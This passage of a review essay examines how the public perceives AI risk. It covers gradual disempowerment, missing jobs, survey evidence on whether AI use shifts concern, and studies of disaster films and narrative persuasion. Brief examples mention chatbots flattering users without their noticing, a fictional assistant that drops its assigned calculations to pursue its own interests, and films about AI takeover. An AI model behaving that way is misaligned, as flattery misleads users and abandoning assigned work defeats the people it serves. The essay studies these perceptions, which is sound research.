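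Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic, and that regulators should monitor several sectors for signs that the whole system is becoming unstable. The advice is sensible, but Kasirzadeh does not say how to set the thresholds for action.

### Would people let this happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for treating the public as passive. Both accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but pay little attention to feedback that could slow it down, such as strikes and protests. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

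Jedlička suggests that workers threatened by AI may be better at organising than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled professionals. People might also revolt before powerful AI arrives, because they expect it. The European Union's stronger protections for workers might soften job losses that would cause turmoil in other countries, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

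These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but resistance could still fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and that countries that limited AI could lose out economically to those that didn't.

Governments could suppress resistance in this way only once they had capable enough systems. Until then, people could still strike, protest and vote effectively. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would become alarmed in time, which is less likely when a harm has no obvious event or culprit. On the other hand, if one country kept people in charge, people elsewhere could compare their lives with life there, and not only with what they had gradually become used to.

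### The jobs that never appeared

AI may already be slowly harming employment. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from employers not hiring people rather than laying them off. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

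White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so the decline didn't show in total employment. Reporters can interview the 500 people a company lays off, but when a company instead leaves 500 posts unfilled over three years, even the people who would have got those jobs don't know it. Polls that ask workers whether they fear for their own jobs also leave out anyone who couldn't find one.

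It is unclear how many of the missing jobs are due to AI. The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, but growth could have slowed for other reasons. Companies had also advertised unusually many jobs during the pandemic recovery, and some may have cut back afterwards because they had enough staff.

More recent figures point to a recovery. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services led job openings in October. The job openings rate for the whole economy was 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025, though the hiring rate held steady. According to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of October's 165,000 new jobs. Even if all 70,000 were white-collar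 jobs, adding 1.5 million at that rate would take about 21 months.

How good the job market looks also depends on the baseline. October's openings rate is encouraging compared with the previous December's, but it is far below the peak of 7.5% in March 2022. Someone who began looking for work in late 2025 might therefore think the market was good, while an older colleague might think it was poor.

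### Loss of skill, trust and shared facts

AI could also gradually damage people's ability to know things, by weakening their skills, their trust in one another or their agreement about basic facts. In Kasirzadeh's fictional scenario for 2040, people can no longer distinguish real documents from fakes, and even a message from a friend might be a forgery.

The Gallup and Pew surveys discussed earlier are a poor substitute for such measurements. Americans have come to trust businesses less with AI, but that is not the same as losing the ability to tell what is true, and their distrust may be sensible if companies deserve less trust. Young people who say that chatbots hurt their creativity may be wrong about their own abilities, and one survey can't show a trend.

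To measure a loss of skill, researchers would need to give comparable people the same test every few years without letting them use AI, starting before most people had come to rely on it. The problem Pauly described with fish stocks could also arise in schools. A teacher who began work in 2026 has never taught a class without chatbots, so she may regard her pupils' unaided writing as normal even if it is much worse than pupils' writing was ten years earlier.

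Finding the cause would be harder still. Americans' trust in the news media had been falling for decades before chatbots existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers could compare places or professions that adopted AI at different times, as Moore and colleagues compared counties that had warmed by different amounts.

### Unnoticed, or noticed and accepted?

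People can fail to react to a slow harm because they don't notice it, or because they notice it and put up with it. The Twitter study may be an example of the second. People still felt worse in extreme weather, so at some level they were aware of it, but they no longer thought it worth mentioning.

Accepting a harm can be reasonable. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may know that she is forgetting how to find her way and think that never getting lost is worth it. Many people might likewise accept the milder form of disempowerment if AI made them rich and governed well. Others might dislike it but see no alternative, like an employee who objects to an AI tool her employer requires.

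Surveys suggest that some slow harms can cause widespread concern, at least when a pollster names them. In YouGov's March poll, about twice as many Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation as about the end of the human race.

People who have not noticed a slow harm might respond to a yes-or-no record or a comparison with a fixed date. If they have accepted the harm because they feel powerless, more information could make them more miserable, and they would need a realistic way to change things.

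Researchers could start to tell these cases apart by asking people now, and again in 2031, which changes they would refuse, such as letting AI reject a loan application with no right of appeal to a person. If more people accepted the change by 2031, they might have found that the system works well, or they might simply have got used to it, perhaps by using AI every day. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether the system had treated applicants worse.

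## Does using AI tools make advanced AI feel nearer?

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though the earlier question was worded differently. Using these tools could make advanced AI feel nearer, but it could also make it seem less dangerous. An accountant who watches a chatbot finish a day's work in five minutes may stop assuming that powerful AI won't arrive until the 2040s. But if its worst mistake in a year of use is inventing a tax rule, she may decide that AI is harmless, or too clumsy to threaten anyone.

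Both could happen to the same person, because she could come to expect AGI sooner and also fear it less.

### Learning about a risk from experience

A well-developed theory offers a reason why using AI tools might reassure people. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome each time, before choosing which gamble to play.

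One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six pairs of gambles, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people give rare events too little weight when they learn from experience.

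Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, or about seven times each. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Hertwig and colleagues also suspected that people give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones.

Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the students may have weighed the outcomes they saw sensibly but seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that seeing too few outcomes does not fully explain why people underweight rare events. The dispute matters less for AI, because a user who has never seen a serious failure may feel safe under either explanation.

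Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 uses. About 90% of users would see no dangerous advice in their first 100 uses (0.999^100), and 37% would still have seen none after 1,000. The 10% who do see a failure in their first 100 uses have seen a failure rate at least ten times the true one, and may become more worried than they should be.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this theory to explain why global warming did not yet frighten people. Weber argued that worry makes people protect themselves, and that personal experience produces worry more effectively than statistics. Serious effects of warming were still rare in many regions, so even farmers and fishermen might not have experienced enough to alarm them. Climate scientists worried more, partly because some had seen the changes in the Arctic themselves and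 partly because their training led them to rely more on models and data.

The problem is worse for extinction, since no user can have seen an example of it. Users also have experience only with today's products, while many catastrophe scenarios involve far more capable systems. A thousand harmless conversations are good evidence that a chatbot is safe for writing letters, but weak evidence of what a more powerful system might do if it ran a power grid.

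People also learn from a failure only if they recognise it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, included a question about whether people had noticed flattery, false certainty or manipulative language in the past week. People whom a chatbot has successfully flattered probably remember the conversation as pleasant and don't recognise the flattery.

### Does extreme weather make people worry about the climate?

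Studies of flooding give mixed evidence on whether experience makes people worry more about climate change. In the 2010 British survey discussed earlier, people who said they had experienced flooding were more concerned about climate change and more confident that their own actions could help. But in a 2008 study in southern England, Lorraine Whitmarsh found that flood victims' views of climate change differed very little from other people's.

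People may not learn anything about the climate from a flood unless they connect the two. Someone who blames the flood on a blocked drain, for example, has no reason to think about climate change.

Prior belief also affects what people think they have experienced. Teresa Myers and colleagues surveyed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011 and found that people who thought they had experienced global warming became more certain it was real, while people who were already certain became more likely to say they had experienced it. People who had not engaged much with the issue were more likely to learn from experience, and those with strong views tended to report experiences that fit them.

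If the same is true of AI, chatbots should change the minds of people who have barely thought about the technology. People who have already made up their minds can fit almost anything into their view. When a chatbot invents a legal case, someone who thinks AI is hype may see proof that it will never amount to much, while someone who fears AI may see a sign that its makers can't control it.

Even a lesson that people do learn may fade, as it seemed to when Americans stopped remarking on unusual weather after a few years.

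### Are users less worried than non-users?

The largest difference between users and non-users comes from Gallup's *AI*, a survey in which Americans chose between two descriptions of the technology. 49% called it the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% said it was very different from earlier technologies and threatens to harm humans and society. Among daily users of generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that create text or images), 71% chose the first description, compared with 35% of people who never used these tools.

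Gallup did not report the gap adjusted for age, gender and education. Young adults use generative AI far more than older people do, but answers barely differed by age or gender, so neither is likely to explain much of the gap. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because someone who thought AI was unlike any earlier technology but would turn out very well had no suitable answer. The responses therefore can't be used to separate how novel AI seems from how dangerous it seems.

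It is also unclear whether people's attitudes to AI formed before or after they started using it. In the same survey, 64% said they would avoid AI in their own lives for as long as possible, and people who dislike a technology presumably try it less. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) treats worry about AI's effects on society as a possible reason people don't use it every week.

A third factor could influence both AI use and concern about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, their trust in science, and whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. A person who trusts scientists might try ChatGPT early and worry little about it, even if using it did not reduce their worry.

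AI users are sometimes more anxious about AI than non-users. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and found that users were slightly more anxious about AI in general and about surveillance and misuse (d of about 0.17 to 0.29 for the reported differences). At the top of that range, the average user would be more anxious than about 61% of non-users. The study also measured fear that AI systems will come to dominate people, but users did not score higher on that scale. The participants came from mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so they may not represent any wider population.

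The survey with the best controls measured knowledge of AI instead of use. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.) reports on 403 Americans who rated their concern about 16 issues in October 2025, from deepfakes to handing more and more control to AI systems. Self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict concern after controlling for age, gender, education, income and politics. Few participants claimed to know nothing or to be experts, so the survey could have missed differences at the extremes.

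Comparisons between age groups can mislead. In *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried about it* (2026), Randal Olson points out that adults under 30 are the age group gloomiest about AI's effect on society and among the heaviest users of chatbots. But the young people who worry may be the ones who avoid chatbots, and adults aged 30 to 49 were slightly more likely to use chatbots every day (34%, compared with 31% of those under 30).

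### What happened to concern as use spread?

If using AI strongly reassured or alarmed people, national opinion should have shifted as millions began using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until 2026. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and only a third of adults had used a chatbot by the summer of 2024, so when concern jumped, most people must have known these tools mainly from news reports and other people's accounts.

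Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults using chatbots rose by about 16 percentage points. In Gallup's survey, concern was 36 points lower among daily users than among non-users. If the new users had gone from the non-users' level of concern to the daily users' level, national concern would have fallen by about 6 points. Pew found that it rose by 1 point. This is a reason to doubt that use alone produced Gallup's gap, although the two organisations asked different questions and bad news about AI could have offset some of the reassurance.

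Other countries have also seen use and unease rise together. In Slovenia, the Center for Social Informatics at the University of Ljubljana found that the share of internet users who used generative AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 80% in May 2026, and that concern about AI's future development and its effect on work and relationships also rose. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that the Swiss public became less willing to accept AI in decision-making. These national figures don't show whose views changed, so new users might have become calmer while everyone else grew more alarmed.

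AI also seems to have become less impressive to the public. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that, for several tasks, more Americans than before thought AI did about as well as people, rather than better. The share who thought AI did better grew only for helping students with homework. These results are consistent with everyday errors making AI look weaker, but they cover the whole public, not only users.

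### Following people as they use AI

Studies that follow the same people can show whether their views change after they start using a tool. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's Department of Transportation before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in 2025. The table combines the results for employees whose overall view of Copilot worsened and for everyone else.

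| Concern about Copilot | Before the trial | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 44% |
| Privacy and data | 56% | 23% |
| Jobs and skills | 18% | 44% |
| No concerns | 18% | 39% |

Using Copilot seems to have reassured the employees about its failures but made more of them worry about what it could do to their work. So each of the opposing predictions was right about a different kind of concern. Worries about jobs and skills grew even though the employees rated Copilot less useful after the trial than they had expected. Some of the worry was about losing skills or relying on the tool too much, which can happen even with a mediocre assistant.

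The employees had little opportunity to see a serious failure. Their managers told them to avoid confidential material and to have a person check everything Copilot produced. They also received training throughout the trial, which could itself have calmed their fears about privacy. The trial had no comparison group, so news about layoffs during those eight weeks could explain some of the increased worry about jobs.

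The employees' overall opinions moved towards the middle. Of the 35 who started out sceptical, 14 became more positive, and 13 of the 19 who started out keenest became less keen. Experience may have corrected both groups' expectations. But people who give extreme answers once tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if their opinions haven't changed, so part of this shift may not be real.

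A five-week study from 2024 provides stronger evidence about cause because it had a comparison group, although it looked at emotional support, not work. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about their lives and feelings for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment to the chatbot increased by 33 percentage points more in the first group. General attitudes towards AI hardly changed, and the groups differed by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 5.6).

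People can evidently grow fond of a particular chatbot without changing their minds about AI as a whole. However, the comparison group could also use AI, and the researchers deliberately recruited people who had tried it before. The study therefore tested the effect of using AI more, not of trying a chatbot for the first time.

Repeated use can also make a system seem more capable. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) saw their chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions. The transport employees, by contrast, had expected more from Copilot than they got. People's conclusions may depend on how much they expected at the start.

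### Does use change views of catastrophe?

Almost all of this evidence is about present harms or AI in general. The closest figure on extinction comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Having worked in technology is a crude measure of experience with AI, since the group could include people who had non-technical jobs or left the industry decades ago. Still, there is no sign in these figures that familiarity with technology makes people much more or less afraid of extinction.

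No survey seems to have compared when users and non-users expect AGI, so it isn't known whether using AI makes it feel closer in time. A panel study could help. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed Americans about generative AI every two months from September 2024 to July 2025, and are still analysing the results. Researchers could use data like these to compare people's attitudes before and after they first tried a chatbot, but to learn about views of catastrophe, they would also need to ask when people expect AGI and how likely they think extinction is.

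### Agents may teach a different lesson

Chatbots mostly respond to instructions with text, while agents can send emails, spend money or change files without a person approving each step. That is closer to what people fear in a catastrophe. Even so, Americans in September's Quinnipiac University Poll were more worried about humans misusing AI than about agents acting on their own.

Reading about an AI system that acts independently makes people see AI as more threatening. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, told 254 Americans about a fictional assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion could do nothing until someone switched it on. In the other, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped the calculations it was meant to do, and read about wind and heat instead. People who read about the independent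 Corion thought AI was more likely to harm people, including future generations (d = 0.28), but they were not significantly more likely to support bans on advanced AI.

Nobody in that experiment used Corion, so it tested the effect of a description, not of experience. Using an agent could be less reassuring than using a chatbot, because rare failures add up over many actions. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions per task, and one action in 1,000 goes seriously wrong. After 100 tasks, or 5,000 actions, more than 99% of users would have had at least one serious failure. With a chatbot that failed once in 1,000 uses, only about 10% would have had one after 100 uses.

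These failures might still not make a catastrophe feel closer. A user whose agent deletes the wrong folder could see the mistake as a small example of AI escaping human control, or she could see it as an ordinary software bug and restore the folder from a backup.

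## Can films and stories make a distant catastrophe feel real?

A film or story can show people what an AI catastrophe would be like, which using a chatbot can't. The best evidence on whether this changes minds comes from two disaster films. *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, got Americans thinking about nuclear war for several weeks but barely changed their views on nuclear policy. *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about sudden climate change, made cinemagoers more willing to act but also led them to think the danger was less likely. Research on stories about AI has only just begun.

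### How stories persuade

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used "transportation" to mean absorption in a story. A transported reader pays attention to little else, pictures the events and has strong feelings about them. Green and Brock suggested three ways this could change beliefs. Absorbed readers are less likely to argue with what they read. Imagined events can feel a little like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. And readers who grow attached to a character may give more weight to that character's beliefs.

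Someone who reads an article about an AI takeover may object that engineers would switch the system off. If she watches a film character try this and fail, she may be too absorbed to raise the objection.

Stories also supply details that arguments leave out. A film has to show specific places and moments, such as a kitchen one morning, so viewers get concrete images whatever year the story is set in.

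Green and Brock used a 15-item questionnaire to measure how absorbed people were in a story. In three of their experiments, people read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied. That could be because people who already held those beliefs found the story more absorbing. But in a fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people agreed with the story less.

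It generally made no difference whether the researchers labelled a story as fact or fiction. Knowing that a film is fiction may therefore do little to protect viewers from its influence.

How realistic a story seems may matter more than whether it is true. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. Those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it, though either could have caused the other. If realism does help to absorb people, a film with a silly plot could be much less persuasive.

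### *The Day After* and nuclear war

In the early 1980s, Americans thought about nuclear war much as they now think about AI catastrophe. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people reported fear when researchers asked about nuclear war but seldom worried about it otherwise. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Their descriptions of what it would be like contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content (burning buildings).

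*The Day After* gave viewers concrete images of a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas, and the misery of the survivors. About 100 million people watched when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, according to Overpeck's *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that the film would turn the public against President Reagan's policies. The National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch the film unattended, as Powell recounts in a master's thesis.

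*The Day After* didn't affect opinion the way either side had expected. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports telephone interviews with 510 Americans shortly before the broadcast and 418 later that evening. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze didn't change, nor did views on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one clear change favoured Reagan. When asked whether he or Walter Mondale, a candidate to replace him, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, 58% refused to pick either after the broadcast, up from 47% before. The journal version of the study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement.

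Samples of that size could easily have missed a shift of three or four percentage points. A bigger problem is that newspapers and broadcasters had been discussing the film for weeks, so people interviewed just before it began may already have been thinking about nuclear war more than usual.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reduced this problem by surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. The second time, people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

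Many of these changes also occurred in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity contributed to its impact. Other news could have contributed too, since the United States and the Soviet Union were in a tense dispute over American missiles in West Germany.

Fiske's review covers dozens of studies of the film and reaches a similar conclusion about salience. Viewers and non-viewers alike thought about nuclear war more, and the effect faded after several weeks. But in study after study, people's policy preferences stayed the same. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase, and the film did not address policy. Some people phoned antinuclear groups afterwards, mainly to ask for information. (Fiske found no effect on people's sense that they could influence the issue, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak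 found that it fell.)

In a small study, *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film aired and 232 after. They concluded that watching it led people to name nuclear issues as a primary concern but did not change how important they thought nuclear war was compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad. A popular film about AI might likewise increase mentions of AI on Gallup's open question without raising its rank when people compare it directly with other issues.

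Reagan's reaction shows that someone can find a film moving without changing his mind. After a private viewing at Camp David, he wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that the film was powerful and had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent. On 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to argue that it showed why his government should continue as before.

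Fiske's explanation for reactions like this is that thinking more about an issue tends to strengthen people's existing views. After a frightening film about AI, a safety campaigner might want a pause even more, while a defence official might become more determined that the United States should build powerful AI before China does.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* and climate change

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down a North Atlantic ocean current, which causes extreme weather around the world and then a new ice age. The film made climate change look sudden and close, so it should have reduced psychological distance in time and place.

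For *Double Impact* (2004), Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Polenz surveyed 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, people thought climate change was less probable, but they were more willing to act and to demand political action. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed 404 filmgoers in Norwich, England, in June 2004 and found a similar pattern. Viewers became more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but less inclined to believe that climate change would cause extreme events.

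These findings are consistent if the film made a climate disaster seem worse but less likely. Viewers who thought the instant ice age was ridiculous may also have become more doubtful about realistic climate damage. Lowe and colleagues report that people had trouble separating the science from the drama. But some of the added doubt may have been reasonable, because scientists considered a sudden collapse of the current improbable.

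The film therefore seems to have made climate change feel closer in time and place but less likely. Menon and Zhang suspected something similar in their experiment on job losses, where participants may have found the earliest date for powerful AI the hardest to believe. Film-makers face a similar problem, because a disaster that unfolds in a few days makes a better film than one that takes fifty years, but audiences may find the faster disaster less credible.

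Viewers also learned some bad science. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) describes a survey by Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge, who questioned some cinemagoers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it were keener to spend money on limiting greenhouse gases but understood the science less well. The money was imaginary, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have paid.

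Anthony Leiserowitz ran two national surveys in the United States for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), one a week before the film's release and one four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. The film considerably changed how its viewers saw the risks of global warming. Leiserowitz also found that many Americans said they were concerned about warming but fewer actively worried about it, which he suggests helps explain why the issue ranked low. The same distinction between concern and active worry could apply to AI.

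### Who watches, and how long does the effect last?

Because people choose which films to see, a difference between viewers and non-viewers may have existed before the film came out. Someone who already worries about the climate, for example, is probably more likely to buy a ticket for a film about it. In Knoxville, Miller and Quarles found that viewers of *The Day After* discussed nuclear issues more than non-viewers did, but this seemed to be because people who discussed such issues were more likely to watch.

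The German and Norwich surveys avoid this problem by comparing the same viewers' answers before and after the film, but their results may apply only to people who go to see disaster films. Viewers also answered the same questions twice within a few hours, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be more worried the second time.

Publicity about a disaster film can reach people who would never choose to watch it. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate change à la Hollywood* credits the interviews and press coverage around *The Day After Tomorrow* with a small boom in interest in the climate, including among people who had paid the subject little attention. The publicity around *The Day After* seems to have had a similar effect. Public argument about a film may raise an issue's salience more than the film itself does.

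Evidence on lasting effects is thin. Reusswig and colleagues phoned 149 of their cinemagoers, 13% of the original sample, about four weeks later, and people who agree to a follow-up call may be unusually interested in the subject. Lowe and colleagues held focus groups after a month. In a review of research on transportation, Green and Appel (2024) describe people as changed "at least temporarily" by a story. If AI catastrophe faded from people's minds as quickly as nuclear war did, a film released in January would have little effect on what voters told Gallup in the summer.

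### Do killer-robot films make the risk easier to dismiss?

Films about dangerous AI have reached most of the public. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though that figure doesn't separate fiction from news. Neither result shows whether the stories changed what anyone believes.

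Trippenbach and colleagues argue that Hollywood has made an AI takeover look like something from a superhero film rather than a serious policy issue. Scholars have complained about Hollywood's influence for years. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), critics often attack film plots instead of serious hypotheses about advanced AI, and have even attributed those plots to writers who had distanced themselves from such stories.

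*The Day After Tomorrow* gives the objection some support, since its viewers came to think the danger less likely. Viewers of *The Terminator* might react the same way. Its villain is Skynet, an AI that sends armed robots to hunt people. Someone who thinks a real catastrophe would have to look like this may reasonably feel safe with a polite chatbot that has no body, and may not consider how an AI could do harm through computer networks or by persuading people to help it.

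However, fiction could make the danger easier to take seriously by giving people something to picture. Green and Brock's results suggest that people don't automatically discount a story because it is fiction. When Stephen Cave and colleagues asked people in Britain about eight common narratives about AI, most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement. More than forty years after *The Terminator* came out, most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Killer-robot films haven't made the idea unbelievable to most people, though it is impossible to know how many would believe it without these films.

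The plot probably matters more than whether the story is fiction. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* praises *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* for portraying subtler and more rational AI systems. Such films might make the danger more believable, while a film about an army of metal skeletons might make it less believable. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch a robot uprising, a realistic drama without robots in which people lose control of AI, or an unrelated film. They should measure both concern and perceived likelihood, because the climate film raised one and lowered the other.

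Past events may also affect whether audiences believe a film. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* succeeded because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and because many people in 1983 remembered the bombing of the Second World War. Their claim that it affected public opinion and policy is overstated, since the surveys found a temporary rise in salience and no change in policy views. But the earlier bombings could explain why the film didn't make nuclear war seem less likely. No AI system has done anything comparable to Hiroshima. The closest precedent may be an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which Engagious found more persuasive than warnings from experts.

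### A test of vivid stories about AI

An early experiment suggests that short stories about AI can raise concern, and that stories focused on one person raise it slightly more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the study, which Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The team drafted the stories with GPT-4 in June 2023 and edited them.

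Concern rose after people read either version. It was higher among those who read about an individual, but by only 0.06 points on the study's scale. Readers also found these stories more vivid, and the difference in vividness accounted for most of the small difference in concern. (A chart caption in the write-up gives the opposite result for vividness, presumably by mistake.)

The study compared two kinds of story, so it can't show how much either raised concern compared with reading nothing. Participants also rated their concern before and after reading a single story, which made the study's purpose fairly obvious.

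The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others drew on real news reports. If distance were the main obstacle, the real and current cases should have had an advantage. But a deadly nerve agent is far more frightening than a facial recognition error, so this doesn't show that distance is irrelevant.

A story about extinction could easily follow one person, such as a nurse whose hospital loses control of its equipment. But readers might feel sorry for the nurse without grasping how much worse the deaths of billions would be.

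### Stories about one's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine, a system that helps people write about what could happen to them, whereas a film shows what could happen to somebody else. Participants answer questions about their circumstances. The system then writes an opening scene set in their life, and they continue the story for six or seven minutes. When they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. Across the two experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%.

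In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the writers imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. One comparison group read about doctors curing a girl's cancer with a new treatment. In the second, with 894 people, the writers imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day, and the comparison group read a scenario from a NATO workshop about a similar attack. A third group in each experiment used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

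In both experiments, the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the people who read a fixed story. But attitudes to policy changed much less in the science experiment than in the satellite one.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that views on science funding were harder to change because they were more settled. News organisations had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellite security over the previous two years, and people's views on it were more closely related to their political ideology. In the science funding experiment, the story also had larger effects on people who knew little about the subject. The table gives these effects in standard deviations.

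| Effect of writing one's own story about science cuts | Everyone | Less familiar with science funding | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the fixed story | 0.16 | 0.32 | Near zero |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.21 | Near zero |

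The experiments also differed in their stories and in how they measured attitudes. The fixed story about science was a hopeful one about a cure, whereas the writers imagined a failure of care, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making a story personal. In the satellite experiment, the researchers asked participants how important satellite security was to them personally, which is close to asking how near the risk feels. That wording can't explain the whole effect, because support for spending also rose (by 0.51), as did willingness to oppose funding cuts (by 0.41).

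Participants' sense that the risk was relevant to their own lives, or closeness, seemed to matter more than their absorption in the story. When Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the two experiments, they found that closeness and absorption together could account for 59% of the effect on attitudes. Almost all of that involved closeness, and absorption on its own added nothing. This is some of the best evidence that reducing psychological distance can change what people want done about a risk. But the researchers measured closeness and attitudes together, right after the writing task, so people may have felt closer to the risk because they had come to care about the policy. Other differences between people could also have affected both answers. The researchers didn't check whether the effects lasted until the next day.

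Judging by the participants' comments, the satellite story seems to have worked because many hadn't realised how much they depended on satellites until they imagined trying to pay for something without them. Similar stories could be written about AI. Someone writing about a day when AI systems stopped obeying instructions might discover that her bank, pharmacy and train all relied on them.

In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about human extinction would probably seem implausible to more people. Some participants in both experiments also focused so much on their own predicament that they forgot the policy question. A story about surviving an AI disaster could similarly lead someone to plan to store food without forming an opinion on how governments should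 regulate AI.

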